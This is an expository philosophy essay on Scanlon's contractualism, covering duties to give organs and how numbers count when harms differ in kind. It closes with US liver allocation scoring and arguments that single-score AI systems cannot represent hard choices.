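Scanlon answers that Parfit has counted only the effects of one operation. The reasons he had in mind in his 1998 book included the general effects of living under a principle. He does not claim to be the first to reply in this way, and mentions Elizabeth Ashford among those who had suggested it. His argument runs as follows:

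1. White needs a reason to reject Keep as a general rule. Her reason is that without it she could demand organs and gain years of life.
2. Under a general rule, anybody may turn out to be a donor or a recipient, so each person has reasons on both sides.
3. Everybody has reason to want to be able to count on keeping their own organs.
4. Under Give, recipients can't count on keeping theirs either. White could keep Grey's organ only until someone came along who would gain more from it, so she could not rely on any particular number of years.
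5. This weakens her reason for rejecting Keep, and Scanlon judges that what remains of it is insufficient. He adds that others may disagree.

Scanlon compares overlooking step 4 to a mistake Kant described. Someone who plans to borrow money on a false promise to repay it needs others to believe such promises, and nobody would if everyone were free to make them falsely. White likewise wants to be able to demand an organ without anyone being able to demand it from her. But the borrower's plan fails completely, since nobody would lend him anything, whereas White would get an organ and might keep it for many years. Scanlon accepts that finding such a contradiction doesn't settle the matter, and that we still have to ask whether the weakened reason is sufficient.

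We can add a third person to see how much it weakens. Suppose that two years after White receives the organ, a student named Green falls ill and would gain 40 years from it. White has 18 of her 20 years left, so under Give she must pass the organ on. The table shows how many years each person gains or loses.

| Rule | Grey | White | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give | −3 | +2 | +40 | +39 |
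| Give, but recipients may keep what they receive | −3 | +20 | 0 | +17 |

White gains little from Give, as Scanlon's argument predicts. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the three would gain 13 years on average, more than if White had kept the organ. An organ changes hands under Give only when the next person would gain more years than the last one loses, so every transfer adds years overall. Step 4 therefore doesn't show that a right to demand organs is worth little in years of life. Under Give, people would exchange a life they can plan for a gamble with good odds, and judging whether they should again requires comparing unlike things.

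The rule in the last row removes most of the difficulty in step 4, because White could count on her 20 years. Green could complain that the rule exempts White but not Grey. Scanlon could also object that people would still be unable to count on keeping the organs they were born with. That objection appeals only to the original owners' security, not to the undermining effect. The undermining effect is also absent from Parfit's example of the arm, because once a stranger's arm is safe, nobody will demand it for a third person. If the rescuer may refuse, it must be because of the burden of the rescue and what people want to be able to count on.

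Step 2 is also open to doubt. Someone with an inherited kidney disease can expect to need an organ, and few people are likely to want hers. John Rawls handled such differences by imagining that people choose principles without knowing their own position, but Scanlon has questioned whether this adequately represents how people justify principles to each other. If she knows her position, she has much stronger reason than most people to reject Keep, and Scanlon has to consider whether that reason is sufficient.

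Reasons of security do not excuse people from every duty to help. In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by can save someone from drowning in a pond with little sacrifice. The right to be rescued is worth just as much to people who may later have to rescue others, so Scanlon thinks they could clearly reject a principle that let the passer-by walk on. He adds that the duty might become burdensome for someone who often walked past a pond where children played. In that case, people should at least try to establish a better arrangement, such as a fence or a lifeguard. By the same reasoning, people who are allowed to keep their organs while alive might still have to support a scheme for donation after death, which does not shorten the donor's life.

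### Choosing for oneself and legislating for all

An argument that relies so heavily on security may seem selfish. Scanlon mentions Bernard Williams's view, in which the projects that give a person's life meaning may appear to override any competing obligation. Scanlon's own test is less one-sided because it also counts other people's reasons for wanting to rely on help. But critics can repeat the charge they made about the Rescue Principle, that people are relying on moral opinions they already hold.

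Each person has reasons on both sides, which suggests an answer. If White were deciding only about her own life, she could ask, as a question of prudence, whether the right to demand an organ is worth giving up secure control of her own organs. If comparisons between people always gave the same answer as comparisons within one life, contractualists would have some assurance that they were not relying on a moral judgment.

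Scanlon therefore asks two questions. The first is whether, considering only her own life, a person has sufficient reason to give up her entitlement to keep her organs in exchange for the ability to demand one in certain conditions. The second is whether that ability is a sufficient reason to reject a general principle that lets other people keep their organs, given their reasons for wanting to keep them.

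If the right to demand an organ is not worth giving up control of one's own body, Scanlon thinks it seems to follow that the rule is not justified, since it's hard to see how that right could justify taking control away from someone else. But if the trade is worth it within a single life, it's harder to conclude that the rule is justified.

In one hypothetical case, a diver and her twin brother are equally healthy and equally likely to need an organ one day. He would give up secure control of his organs for the right to demand one, while she would rather keep control and risk not getting one. Scanlon thinks both choices may be reasonable. If so, the brother's reason for making that trade himself may not be sufficient for imposing it on his sister, because that would deny her an option she has sufficient reason to prefer. People have reason to want control of their organs, and also to want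 to decide for themselves whether to trade it for something else. The second reason makes no difference when each twin chooses alone, but it matters when one of them proposes a rule for both.

So a hard comparison within one life adds a reason to the comparison between people. The strength of that reason depends on why the comparison is hard. Suppose the two arrangements were exactly equally good for anyone with the twins' prospects. If doctors then found a way to add one week to the life of everybody living under Give, the diver would have decisive reason to accept Give, and there would be no reasonable choice left to protect. But she could probably still prefer control, just as many people remained undecided after a small improvement to the lawyer's career. If the arrangements are on a par, or stand in no relation of strength at all, she can prefer control without making a mistake. If one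 arrangement is better but nobody can tell which, one of the twins is mistaken. The diver would then need a different reason for wanting to decide, such as knowing more about her own life than a legislator does.

### Does the reason to decide always favour liberty?

The diver's brother could reply that Keep denies him an option too. He wants to be able to demand an organ and is willing to owe one in return, but Keep only lets people offer them. If denying people an option they have sufficient reason to prefer counts against Give, it should count against Keep as well.

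Keep leaves more room than Give for both twins' choices. Under Keep, the brother can form a pool with others who think as he does, in which each promises an organ to any member who would gain many more years from it, and the diver can stay out. Give does not let anyone opt out.

How much this helps depends on whether such a pool would work. People who expected to need an organ would be keen to join, while those who expected others to ask for theirs would stay away, so the pool might contain few usable organs. People would also have to join before they fell ill. A child born with failing kidneys never had that chance, and her parents could fairly object to being told that she had a choice under Keep.

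Sometimes the reason to decide is missing. Suppose White needed half a litre of Grey's blood, and giving it would take Grey only an afternoon. Hardly anyone would have sufficient reason to give up the right to life-saving blood in order to protect an occasional free afternoon. Only one choice would be reasonable, so a rule requiring it would not take away a reasonable alternative, and the case would be much like the pond. A contractualist who accepts Scanlon's argument may therefore have to say that Grey must give the blood, even though it is as much a part of his body as the organ was.

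In other cases both people want to decide, and no arrangement can satisfy both. The postman and the shopkeeper might weigh liberty against safety differently, but if he goes on his round, she faces the risk whether or not she would have accepted it, so they can't form separate pools. Both have reason to want a say in the rule, but the health authority can't determine from this which rule to choose.

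### A clear permission from an unclear comparison

Scanlon himself raises another difficulty. It seems clear that Grey may keep his organ, but much less clear how people's reasons for wanting secure possession of their organs compare with their reasons for wanting to be able to demand help from others who would lose less by giving it. This makes it doubtful that the permission depends on the comparison. An unclear comparison is less troubling for many other duties to help, because people are often unsure where those duties end.

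Scanlon again asks what the alternative would be. One is Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that an entitlement like Grey's does not depend on the strength of people's conflicting reasons. But then White can ask why she should accept this entitlement as a justification for letting her die, and Scanlon thinks she is owed an answer. He recalls Elizabeth Anscombe's claim that the idea of a moral law becomes empty once people stop believing in God as the lawgiver. Jeremy Bentham thought that words like "ought" and "right" had no meaning apart from utility. In Scanlon's view, both were right to ask why anyone should treat moral requirements as authoritative.

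Scanlon also considers the less ambitious alternative that people who think about Grey may only be working out how best to understand standards that are already generally accepted. They value the protection these standards give them and would like to believe that everyone has reason to accept them. On this view, contractualism gives a new account of what moral judgments are about, in order to supply the reasons people hope for.

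That would explain the difference in clarity well. People can be certain that a rule forbids opening other people's letters before considering whether the rule is justified. But if they are certain about Grey for the same reason, their certainty is poor evidence that his entitlement can be justified to White. Scanlon would also have to give up some of his ambition, since he wants contractualism to give a plausible account of how people think about right and wrong.

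Contractualists can also reply that they don't need a precise comparison to reach a clear verdict. Grey may keep his organ if the reasons for control are stronger. He may also keep it if the comparison is hard, provided that people's reason to decide for themselves counts against Give and not equally against Keep. He would have to give it up only if White's complaint were clearly stronger even after counting that reason. We can be sure that it isn't without knowing exactly how the complaints compare, just as we can be sure that a parcel is under the weight limit without knowing what it weighs.

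This reply works only while the comparison is fairly close. Suppose giving up the organ would shorten Grey's life by three months, or by three weeks, instead of three years, while White still gains 20 years. The case for requiring the gift grows stronger as Grey's loss shrinks, and eventually few people choosing for themselves would refuse the exchange. Yet someone who is sure that Grey may keep his organ when he would lose three years may be just as sure when he would lose three weeks. If her certainty came from comparing the reasons, we would expect it to fade as Grey's loss shrank, and also if such demands became so rare that nobody needed to worry about them.

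Scanlon could accept that Grey must make the gift when he would lose only three weeks by it. He thinks that even judgments that seem clearly true are open to revision, and he does not consider contractualism flawed just because it requires more of people than they are used to. Grey's duty would be easier to accept if it did not also mean that someone could take the organ by force. Grey might owe White the gift even though nobody may operate on Grey without his consent, just as people can owe each other gratitude that nobody may force them to give.

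Alternatively, Scanlon could say that counting the weeks Grey would lose leaves out part of his burden. Even an unenforced duty would give other people claims on the inside of Grey's body, and he may have strong reason to object to this however little time he would lose. Scanlon would still have to explain why that reason is sufficient when White could gain 20 years, and he could not do so by saying that the organ is Grey's by right.

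## One death or several people paralysed: how numbers count when harms differ in kind

Grey had to justify himself only to White. If Grey's organs could have saved five people, a contractualist would also have had to say whether the number of people mattered. Scanlon's new account is meant to let numbers count, which pairwise comparison cannot do.

### One stranger or two

Suppose the tide is rising around two rocks. A plumber is on one, and a tailor and a cook are on the other. A woman in a boat can reach only one rock in time, and anyone she leaves behind will drown. All three are strangers to her. Most people think she should save the two, but all three have equally strong complaints against being left. If we compare the complaints one pair at a time, it seems she may go to either rock.

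In his 1998 book, Scanlon tried to avoid this result with a tie-breaking argument. If the cook were safe at home, the complaints of the plumber and the tailor would balance, and the rescuer could save either man. With the cook on the rock, a principle that still let her choose either side would allow her to decide as if he weren't there. The cook could reasonably reject that principle on the ground that it gives his life no significance, so his presence breaks the tie.

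Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this doesn't show any single person can reject the principle. As Scanlon now reports the objection, the tailor and the cook each have a personal reason to reject the principle, since each wants to live. Neither reason is sufficient by itself, because the plumber has an equivalent one. The cook's protest that his presence makes no difference is a criticism of pairwise comparison itself, not a further personal reason. Scanlon thinks the criticism is right, because contractualists say that moral principles must take everybody's reasons into account.

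Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, describes another weakness. If the cook wants only to make a difference, the rescuer could hold a lottery that gives the plumber one chance in three and the other two people two chances in three. The cook would then have made a difference, but the rescuer might still save the plumber.

Scanlon's replacement starts from the fact that one person's reasons can add up. A father wants to stay at work and revise a paper, but his wife would like his help and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. He might have sufficient reason to stay if only one of them wanted him at home, but not if both do. Similarly, the plumber has two reasons not to reject a principle that permits the rescuer to save the other two, since the tailor would otherwise die and so would the cook.

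Following Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar, Scanlon holds that equivalent reasons counterbalance each other. The plumber's reason to live counterbalances the tailor's, and nothing remains to oppose the cook's. So the plumber can't reasonably reject the principle, and the rescuer may save the tailor and the cook.

It is harder to show that the rescuer must save the larger group, especially when there are several people on each rock. Suppose there are three people on one rock and four on the other. One of the four, a teacher, wants to reject a principle that permits the rescuer to save the three. Their three lives all count as reasons against rejecting it. But the teacher can't add her companions' reasons to her own, because they are not personal to her. Scanlon accepts this asymmetry, in which only reasons against rejecting a principle add up.

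Three reasons seem to oppose the teacher's one. Scanlon replies that if the teacher rejects the principle, her three companions will survive too, so there is less to be said against rejecting it. Their reasons counterbalance those of the three people on the other rock, leaving no reason to oppose hers. Each of her companions can make the same argument, so a rescuer who goes to the smaller group wrongs each of the four individually. The companions' presence doesn't strengthen the teacher's reason, but it makes that reason sufficient for rejecting the principle.

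When all the harms are alike, the asymmetry affects only who can complain and how, and the rescuer must still go to the larger group. Zhang thinks each member's claim becomes stronger as that group grows, so that someone in a group of a million has a stronger complaint than someone in a group of two. Scanlon disagrees, saying only that the rescuer would wrong more people by not saving them.

All of this depends on the complaints being equivalent. Scanlon calls that a substantial assumption even when every complaint is about death. It would be false, for example, if the people on one rock were much younger and so had stronger reasons to want to live.

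### A death against ten or eleven paralyses

After a train crash, a rescue team can reach only one of two carriages in time. A conductor in the front carriage will die without help. The passengers in the rear carriage will survive, but without help they will never walk again. If there is only one passenger, the team should save the conductor. If there are a thousand, most people would save the passengers.

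Scanlon says that to extend his argument to such cases, we would have to specify how many cases of paraplegia can counterbalance a death in the given context, but he doesn't give a number. He knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones, and points out that other moral theories need one too.

Suppose it takes exactly ten complaints of paralysis to counterbalance one complaint of death. With 11 passengers, any one of them could reject a principle that permits the team to save the conductor, because the other ten passengers' complaints would counterbalance his and leave hers unopposed. With ten passengers, the two sides would balance and the team could go to either carriage. With nine, the conductor could reject a principle that permits the team to leave him to die. The passengers' complaints never merge into a single large complaint, but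 a group of them can offset his.

The small-improvement test makes it hard to believe that there is an exact number of passengers at which the two sides balance. Suppose neither side seems to have the better case when there are ten passengers. If the sides were exactly balanced, an 11th passenger would settle the matter, as the cook did on the rock. But even with 11 passengers, it doesn't seem clear that the team must leave the conductor to die. The conductor's complaint and the passengers' may be on a par rather than equal, in which case adding one more person need not settle the matter.

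The 11th passenger could protest, like the cook, that the team is deciding as if she weren't there. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) suggests a reply. It separates two features of voting rules. A rule has "Anonymity" if it makes no difference who casts which vote, and "Responsiveness" if a single voter who changes sides can always break a tie. Under a two-thirds rule, one more vote in favour often changes nothing, but every vote counts equally. The 11th passenger likewise counts as much as each of the other ten. Enough passengers would tip the balance together, even if no one of them might have done so alone.

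### Why complaints on a par don't cancel

Scanlon's method also depends on a kind of cancelling that works for equal complaints but not for complaints on a par. Here is an example invented for this report. Let L be the complaint of someone who would lose the last two years of a long life. Let C be the complaint of someone who would spend 30 years unable to walk, and C+ the complaint of someone who would suffer the same paralysis and also lose the use of a thumb. C+ is stronger than C. Suppose L and C are on a par, and losing the use of a thumb adds too little to make C+ stronger than L, so L and C+ are also on a par.

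A rescuer can help only one of two pairs of people. In the first pair, one person has C+ and the other has L. In the second, one has L and the other has C. The verdict depends on how we cancel the complaints.

| Method | Complaints that cancel | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like | L with L | C+ against C | Help side one |
| Across kinds | C+ with L, and L with C | Nothing | Help either side |

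Both rows contain the same people with the same injuries. This can't happen when we cancel only equal complaints whose strengths add up. If *a* = *b*, we can remove *a* from one side and *b* from the other without changing the difference between the sides, since (*x* + *a*) − (*y* + *b*) = *x* − *y*. If L were equal in strength to both C and C+, then C and C+ would also be equal to each other, but we have assumed they aren't.

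The rescuer should surely help side one. The two sides stand to lose exactly the same things, except that side one also stands to lose a thumb. The person with C+ can therefore say that her companion's complaint offsets the identical one on side two, and that her own is stronger than the one that remains. But if we may also cancel complaints that differ in kind, someone on side two can reply that no complaint remains on either side.

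A contractualist could avoid the problem by cancelling only equal complaints. That gives the right answer here but doesn't help in the train crash case. The conductor's complaint isn't equal to any passenger's, and if ten of the passengers' complaints together are on a par with his, they aren't equal to it either, so no complaints cancel and Scanlon's argument can't be applied.

### A range of acceptable exchange rates

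Contractualists could instead accept a range of rates for weighing paralyses against a death. Suppose, using invented figures, that it is reasonable to set the number of paralyses that counterbalances one death anywhere from five to 20, and unreasonable to set it outside that range. If every acceptable rate favours one side, the team must save that side. Otherwise, it may save either.

| Passengers | At 5 to a death | At 10 to a death | At 20 to a death | What the team may do |
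|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Save the conductor | Save the conductor | Save the conductor | Save the conductor |
| 10 | Save the passengers | Save either | Save the conductor | Save either |
| 11 | Save the passengers | Save the passengers | Save the conductor | Save either |
| 25 | Save the passengers | Save the passengers | Save the passengers | Save the passengers |

Adding the 11th passenger changes the verdict at one rate, but it doesn't change what the team may do. The range also gives the right answer about the thumb. At any single rate, L, C and C+ have definite strengths and L plus C+ is greater than L plus C, so every rate favours side one. L and C might be equal at one rate but not at the others, so nobody is entitled to cancel one against the other.

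This seems the most promising way to keep Scanlon's argument. Contractualists don't have to defend a single exchange rate, only the claims that four paralyses are too few to balance a death and that 21 are more than enough. But Scanlon wonders how to understand such questions about equivalence, and whether the answers would be moral judgments that people make independently of contractualism. If they are, contractualists have relied on some of the morality they were trying to explain, as critics suspected they had with the Rescue Principle.

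Zhang explains why numbers count without appealing to cancelling. If the rescuer in the boat saves the plumber, she treats his life as important enough to justify giving up two others. If she gives the tailor's life equal consideration, she should have even stronger reason to save him when only one person would die as a result. The tailor can therefore object that she gave up two lives for the plumber but was no more willing to give up one for him. This complaint is about how she treated him personally, although it depends on how many people would die.

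When harms differ in kind, Zhang requires that what we are willing to give up for each of two people not be out of proportion to the weight of their interests. If enough passengers face paralysis, a team that saves the conductor's life instead gives up a great deal for him. Each passenger can then complain that the team was unwilling to give up even a much smaller amount for her.

Zhang doesn't say how many passengers are enough, but a strict reading of the requirement sets the number surprisingly high. Suppose that avoiding death is ten times as weighty an interest as avoiding paralysis, and that preventing ten paralyses is as valuable as saving one life. A team that saves the conductor and leaves 50 passengers gives up 50 paralyses' worth of value for him. It should therefore be willing to give up a tenth of that, or five paralyses' worth, for any one passenger. But to save her and the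 others, it would have to let the conductor die, a loss worth ten paralyses, so she has no complaint. She would have one only if there were more than 100 passengers, whereas 11 would be enough if we counterbalanced complaints at the same rate.

In general, if a death is *r* times as weighty as a paralysis, a passenger can complain only when there are more than *r*² passengers. Squaring *r* magnifies any imprecision in it. If every value from 5 to 20 is acceptable, the threshold lies anywhere from 25 to 400. Zhang could avoid these figures by reading "proportion" more loosely, but he would still need some idea of how much weightier death is than paralysis.

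### Which harms can count against a death

If ten cases of paralysis can counterbalance a death, some huge number of headaches might do so too. To avoid this conclusion, Scanlon suggested in 1998 that a lesser harm can count against a greater one only if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater. On this view, paralysis is relevant to death but a headache isn't, however many people have one.

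Relevance also limits what can break a tie. In an example from Kamm, a rescuer can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Zhang denies that the sore throat requires the rescuer to choose the second option, even if the two complaints about death are exactly equal and any small addition might seem decisive. If he is right, making one of the tied complaints slightly stronger breaks the tie, but adding someone with an irrelevant complaint to one side does not.

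Alex Voorhoeve has suggested that my harm is relevant to yours if I would be permitted to spare myself rather than you. Perhaps I may keep the use of my legs rather than save a stranger's life, but I may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Zhang objects that a promise could change what I may do for myself without changing which harms are relevant. If I have solemnly promised to save a friend's life even at the cost of both my arms, I may not put my arms first, but a third party who has to choose between us should still take them into account. Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that Voorhoeve's test implies a spurious correlation between egoism and support for adding up harms. The more selfish we permit people to be, the more lesser harms become relevant, but opinions about selfishness shouldn't determine how a neutral rescuer treats strangers.

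Zhang's own account begins with a stamp collector who needs $900 for a rare stamp and would inherit money if his uncle died. The stamp would improve his collection, but this is not even a weak reason to hide his uncle's asthma medicine. Zhang says the value of the uncle's life "disables" the reason. Similarly, we normally have a reason to relieve someone's headache, but that reason disappears when relieving it means that another person dies.

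Zhang uses a Rembrandt to show how disabling differs from outweighing. A parent struggling to support her family sells the painting to a buyer who will destroy it. She may have misjudged how valuable it is, but her family's needs are the sort of thing that can count against preserving it. Someone who folds the painting to steady a wobbly table has misunderstood what kind of value it has. Zhang thinks letting a person die to prevent headaches is a mistake of this second kind.

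Scanlon's best-known example is the Transmitter Room. A technician has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is in great pain. Rescuers can help him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a match that a very large number of viewers are enjoying. In 1998 Scanlon refused to add up the viewers' complaints. He now thinks this was a mistake, and that he should have asked which reasons are relevant to the decision.

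On Scanlon's new reading, viewers have more at stake than enjoying the match. The company has led them to expect an uninterrupted broadcast, and they may have planned their evening around it or paid for it. The company is therefore like someone deciding whether to break a promise in order to help a third person. Scanlon thinks the technician's pain is clearly sufficient reason to disappoint the viewers. The company's obligation to each viewer then lapses, so there are no such obligations to add up, however many people are watching.

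However, if the company wants to switch off the transmitter for routine maintenance, its obligations still apply. It should choose a time when few people are watching, so the number of viewers matters here. A harm's relevance can't depend only on how serious it is, because the interruption may be just as annoying in both cases. It also depends on what the decision is about and on the relationships between the people involved.

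If anything, the company's assurance should strengthen the viewers' case. Scanlon argues that if their complaints don't count against the technician's even with the assurance, mere enjoyment won't count either when the viewers are strangers and no one has promised them anything. But that step requires a further judgment about what people must take into account when someone else is in great pain. Scanlon accepts that relevance is "broadly speaking a moral question", and that this weakens the theory's explanatory power. He sees no circularity as long as contractualists can answer the question by their own method. He thinks they can in the Transmitter Room, but allows that they may not be able to more generally.

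Even with a complete account of relevance, the rescue team wouldn't know how many paralyses balance a death. They would know only that the passengers' complaints count, which they already believed. Such an account can also create a problem about the order in which we cancel complaints, as a case adapted from Zhang shows. Suppose minor harms are relevant to paralysis but not to death, 15 paralyses outweigh one death, and a million minor harms outweigh 15 paralyses. On one side, one person faces death and a million people face minor harms. On the other, 15 people face paralysis and another million face the same minor harms.

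If we cancel the minor harms against each other, the 15 paralyses outweigh the death, and we should prevent them. If we instead use the million minor harms on the side of the death to cancel the paralyses, the million on the other side remain, but they are irrelevant to a death, so we should save the person who would die. Zhang prefers the first method because the second lets a million people on one side affect the result, but not a million people with the same injuries on the other.

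This is a good reason in his case, but it doesn't solve the problem about the thumb. When we cancelled C+ with L and L with C, all four people took part and nobody could complain of being left out. Zhang also starts with the weakest claims, but neither L nor C is weaker than the other, so this doesn't settle which to begin with. He would have to add a rule that like complaints cancel first.

### Refusing to compare people

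In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek rejected adding up different people's losses. He would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him, but he could not bring himself to think of people this way. He is moved to rescue someone because he realises that this person is terribly concerned about what will happen to them, as he would be in their place. Nobody suffers both the tailor's death and the cook's, so on his view the rescuer may save the plumber instead of the two of them.

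Muñoz corrects two common misunderstandings of this view. Taurek does limit what the rescuer may do. She must save someone if she can do so with little sacrifice, and if she goes to the rock with two people, she may not take the tailor and leave the cook when there is room for both. Taurek also says he would toss a coin himself if all he wanted was to show equal concern for everyone, but he doesn't say that the rescuer must.

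Kamm's argument against Taurek doesn't seem to require adding up lives. Saving the tailor and the cook is better than saving only the tailor, because it is better for the cook and worse for nobody. Saving only the tailor is just as good as saving only the plumber. So saving the tailor and the cook is better than saving the plumber. Muñoz replies that Taurek can deny that two people's deaths are equally bad in the sense that lets us substitute one for the other in a comparison. Each death is a loss to a different person, so the two losses may be on a par rather than equally bad. If they are, saving the tailor and the cook can be better than saving only the tailor without being better than saving the plumber.

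This reply would remove the difference between the rocks and the train crash. Counterbalancing would fail even when every harm is a death, because the plumber's complaint wouldn't be equivalent to the tailor's. Scanlon can answer that contractualists compare generic reasons. The plumber and the tailor both want to live, and if nothing else distinguishes them, they have the same reason. The conductor and the passengers have different reasons, so their complaints are more plausibly on a par.

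Muñoz argues that Taurek treats people as equals just as much as his opponents do, because his view works like a rule of unanimity, under which every voter has the same veto. Zhang's argument from equal consideration doesn't refute Taurek, because it assumes that two deaths are worse than one, which he would deny. Muñoz still finds Taurek's view extreme, "bordering on incredible", and suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle the question. Accepting parity doesn't commit anyone to a view that extreme. When two things are on a par, a large enough improvement to one can make it better than the other, so someone who accepts parity could let a rescuer choose between saving one person and saving two, but require her to save a million rather than one.

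Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman (2006) tried to show, without adding up losses, that we should save the larger group. In their example, an officer can send armour either to an outpost with one soldier or to another with five, and any soldier without armour will die. He ought to distribute the armour equally but can't supply both outposts. They argue that he should come as close to an equal distribution as possible, which means giving armour to the five.

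Muñoz points out that some ordinary measures of inequality don't support this. If we count the pairs of soldiers who end up unequal, there are five such pairs whichever outpost gets the armour, and none if nobody gets any. Hsieh and his colleagues rely on a special duty to spread rescue widely, which other egalitarians need not accept.

The argument also fits the train crash badly, because all six soldiers need the same thing for the same reason, while the conductor needs help to stay alive and the passengers need it to walk. If the team's only aim were to help as many people as possible, it would save two passengers from paralysis and let the conductor die. To avoid this, it would have to consider how much more the conductor stands to lose, which again requires comparing death with paralysis.

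In *Incomparable Numbers*, Walden (2020) gives a more general argument against comparing people. Walden argues that to compare the value of two things, we have to be able to imagine having one without the other. While we are planning an activity that couldn't exist without a particular person, we can't also imagine doing it without that person. Suppose two friends plan to go sailing together. One of them can ask whether Captain Bligh would generally be a better sailor than her friend, but it makes no sense for her to ask whether Bligh would be better for their sail, because without her friend it would be a different sail.

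Walden thinks moral reasoning is an activity of this kind, because it involves holding ourselves accountable to particular people. Someone who wants to borrow Greg's car without permission has to be able to answer to Greg, and nobody else can take his place. The rescuer likewise has to answer to the plumber, the tailor and the cook. If she compares their value, even by judging them equal, she stops treating them as partners in her reasoning. Walden therefore objects to the tie-breaking argument and to the version of Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman's argument that he considers, because both rely on the claim that people have equal value. He raises the same objection to tossing a coin on the ground that everyone has equal value.

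A contractualist can reply that she is comparing people's complaints, not their value. Walden suspects that if people's value is incomparable, their claims on us are too, but his argument doesn't clearly extend that far. We can ask how strong the conductor's complaint is without imagining a moral community that excludes him, and he can help answer. Walden also has to let us compare what people stand to lose, or we couldn't put the conductor's life before a passenger's headache. But then we still need to know how many paralyses count for as much as a death. Walden leaves open whether morality recommends any particular choice to the rescuer.

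## Allocating donated livers: what a scoring machine can and cannot detect

A computer that ranks patients for a donated liver has to put someone first, whereas the rescuer in the boat could hesitate between two rocks. Suppose a donor dies in a hospital in the United States. An electrician 50 nautical miles from the hospital and a librarian 450 nautical miles from it are both waiting for a liver. Doctors measure how urgently each patient needs a transplant using the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score from 6 to 40 that is higher for patients in more danger of dying soon. The electrician's score is 28 and the librarian's is 34.

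The librarian can object to a rule that keeps livers close to home, because she may die as a result of where she lives. If livers are instead sent across the country, the electrician can object that he would lose one that could have reached him quickly, and that it may work less well for whoever receives it because livers deteriorate on long journeys. Policymakers have to decide how much travel, expense and risk to accept so that the sickest patients have similar chances everywhere. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2026) uses this decision to argue that AI systems, as engineers now build them, cannot identify hard comparisons.

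### Sharing livers over longer distances

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American allocation policy, used to offer livers within local areas and regions first. A patient could have a much lower chance of a transplant than someone a few miles away across a boundary. In February 2020, OPTN replaced the regions with "acuity circles" of fixed sizes around the donor's hospital. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* describes the common criticism that a 150-nautical-mile circle around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while the same circle around Salt Lake City is mostly thinly populated.

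Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven types of rule in a simulation. They used American records of patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011, ran each version of a rule 20 times, and averaged the results. One type of rule, continuous scoring, has almost no boundaries. Apart from a small group of extremely urgent patients, who come first if they are within 600 nautical miles, it ranks everyone in the country by a single formula:

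score = *M* − λ × *d*

Here *M* is the patient's MELD score, *d* is the distance to the donor's hospital, and λ is the penalty for each nautical mile. If λ is 0.01, the librarian scores 34 − 4.5 = 29.5 and the electrician scores 28 − 0.5 = 27.5, so she gets the liver. If λ is 0.02, she scores 25 and he scores 27, so he gets it. If λ is zero, distance doesn't affect the score.

For each version, the researchers recorded how many patients died, how far the organs travelled, and how much sicker patients had to be in some regions than in others to receive a liver. Wang explains that they then plotted the best available trade-offs and left the choice among them to policymakers. In *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020) report that continuous scoring had the lowest overall mortality when it used a machine-learning prediction of each patient's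 risk of death in place of MELD, but they doubt whether doctors and patients would accept such a "black box".

The simulator's predictions should be read with some caution. In 2013 OPTN began to share livers across whole regions for patients with MELD scores of 35 or more. The simulator had predicted that the transplant rate in this group would rise from 862 to 1,258 per 100 years of waiting, and it rose from 1,086 to 1,478. Kasiske and colleagues conclude that the simulator reliably predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Their figures show, however, that it got the direction wrong for deaths among patients in the most urgent category. It predicted a rise from 458 to 502 per 100 years of waiting, but deaths fell from 542 to 396.

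Contractualists would set aside these totals and consider the risk a rule imposes on someone in the librarian's position and on someone in the electrician's. Kasiske and colleagues take a similar view for different reasons. They argue that doctors should allocate organs to individuals rather than regions, and warn against treating everyone in a poor area as poor.

### A score always gives an answer

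If a computer ranks patients by a single score, the ranking is complete, however different their situations are, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The electrician and the librarian tie only if λ is exactly 0.015, when both score 27.25, and one more MELD point for either patient would break the tie. Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they aren't equal, which is a stronger sense than the lack of a common unit. Two patients ranked by a single score can't be incommensurable in this sense.

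Officials who use a score needn't believe that every comparison has an answer. Wang notes that engineers choose the weights in self-driving cars for practical reasons, and that nobody claims those weights are a defensible ethical judgment about risk. A liver doesn't last long outside the body, so a rule that always ranks the patients is useful even if some of its results are arbitrary. But officials can't tell from the scores which results are arbitrary, because 29.5 against 27.5 looks the same whether every sensible value of λ would favour the librarian or only some would.

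Bertsimas and colleagues also tested a version that rounds distances to the nearest 50 nautical miles, to stop trivial differences in location from affecting the ranking. Rounding has the same drawback as Alexy's grades. Hospitals 74 and 76 nautical miles away count as 50 and 100, so at a λ of 0.02 a difference of two nautical miles lowers a patient's score by a whole MELD point.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had already used Ruth Chang's theory of parity to argue that AI cannot resolve hard choices and that people should not ask it to. Every machine-learning system, he argued, needs an objective function, a formula that reduces all the good and bad aspects of its results to one number. If two options are on a par, no such numbers can represent how they compare.

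His argument also applies to systems that learn what people value from their choices, an approach associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If Chang is right that committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason, a person has no settled preference to discover before she commits. Goodman infers that even a perfect observer could not learn her values from her behaviour, because they partly depend on what she decides.

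Goodman's conclusion that AI "cannot" resolve hard choices needs qualifying. A computer can easily select the librarian or the electrician, but it can't use a single score to represent them as comparable without ranking one above the other or treating them as equal. Wang also complains that Goodman considered only supervised and reinforcement learning, though Goodman wrote before ChatGPT appeared. Wang thinks Goodman and Chang never properly explain why AI systems should recognise hard choices, when people have long been content to let ordinary computer programs make decisions without recognising them.

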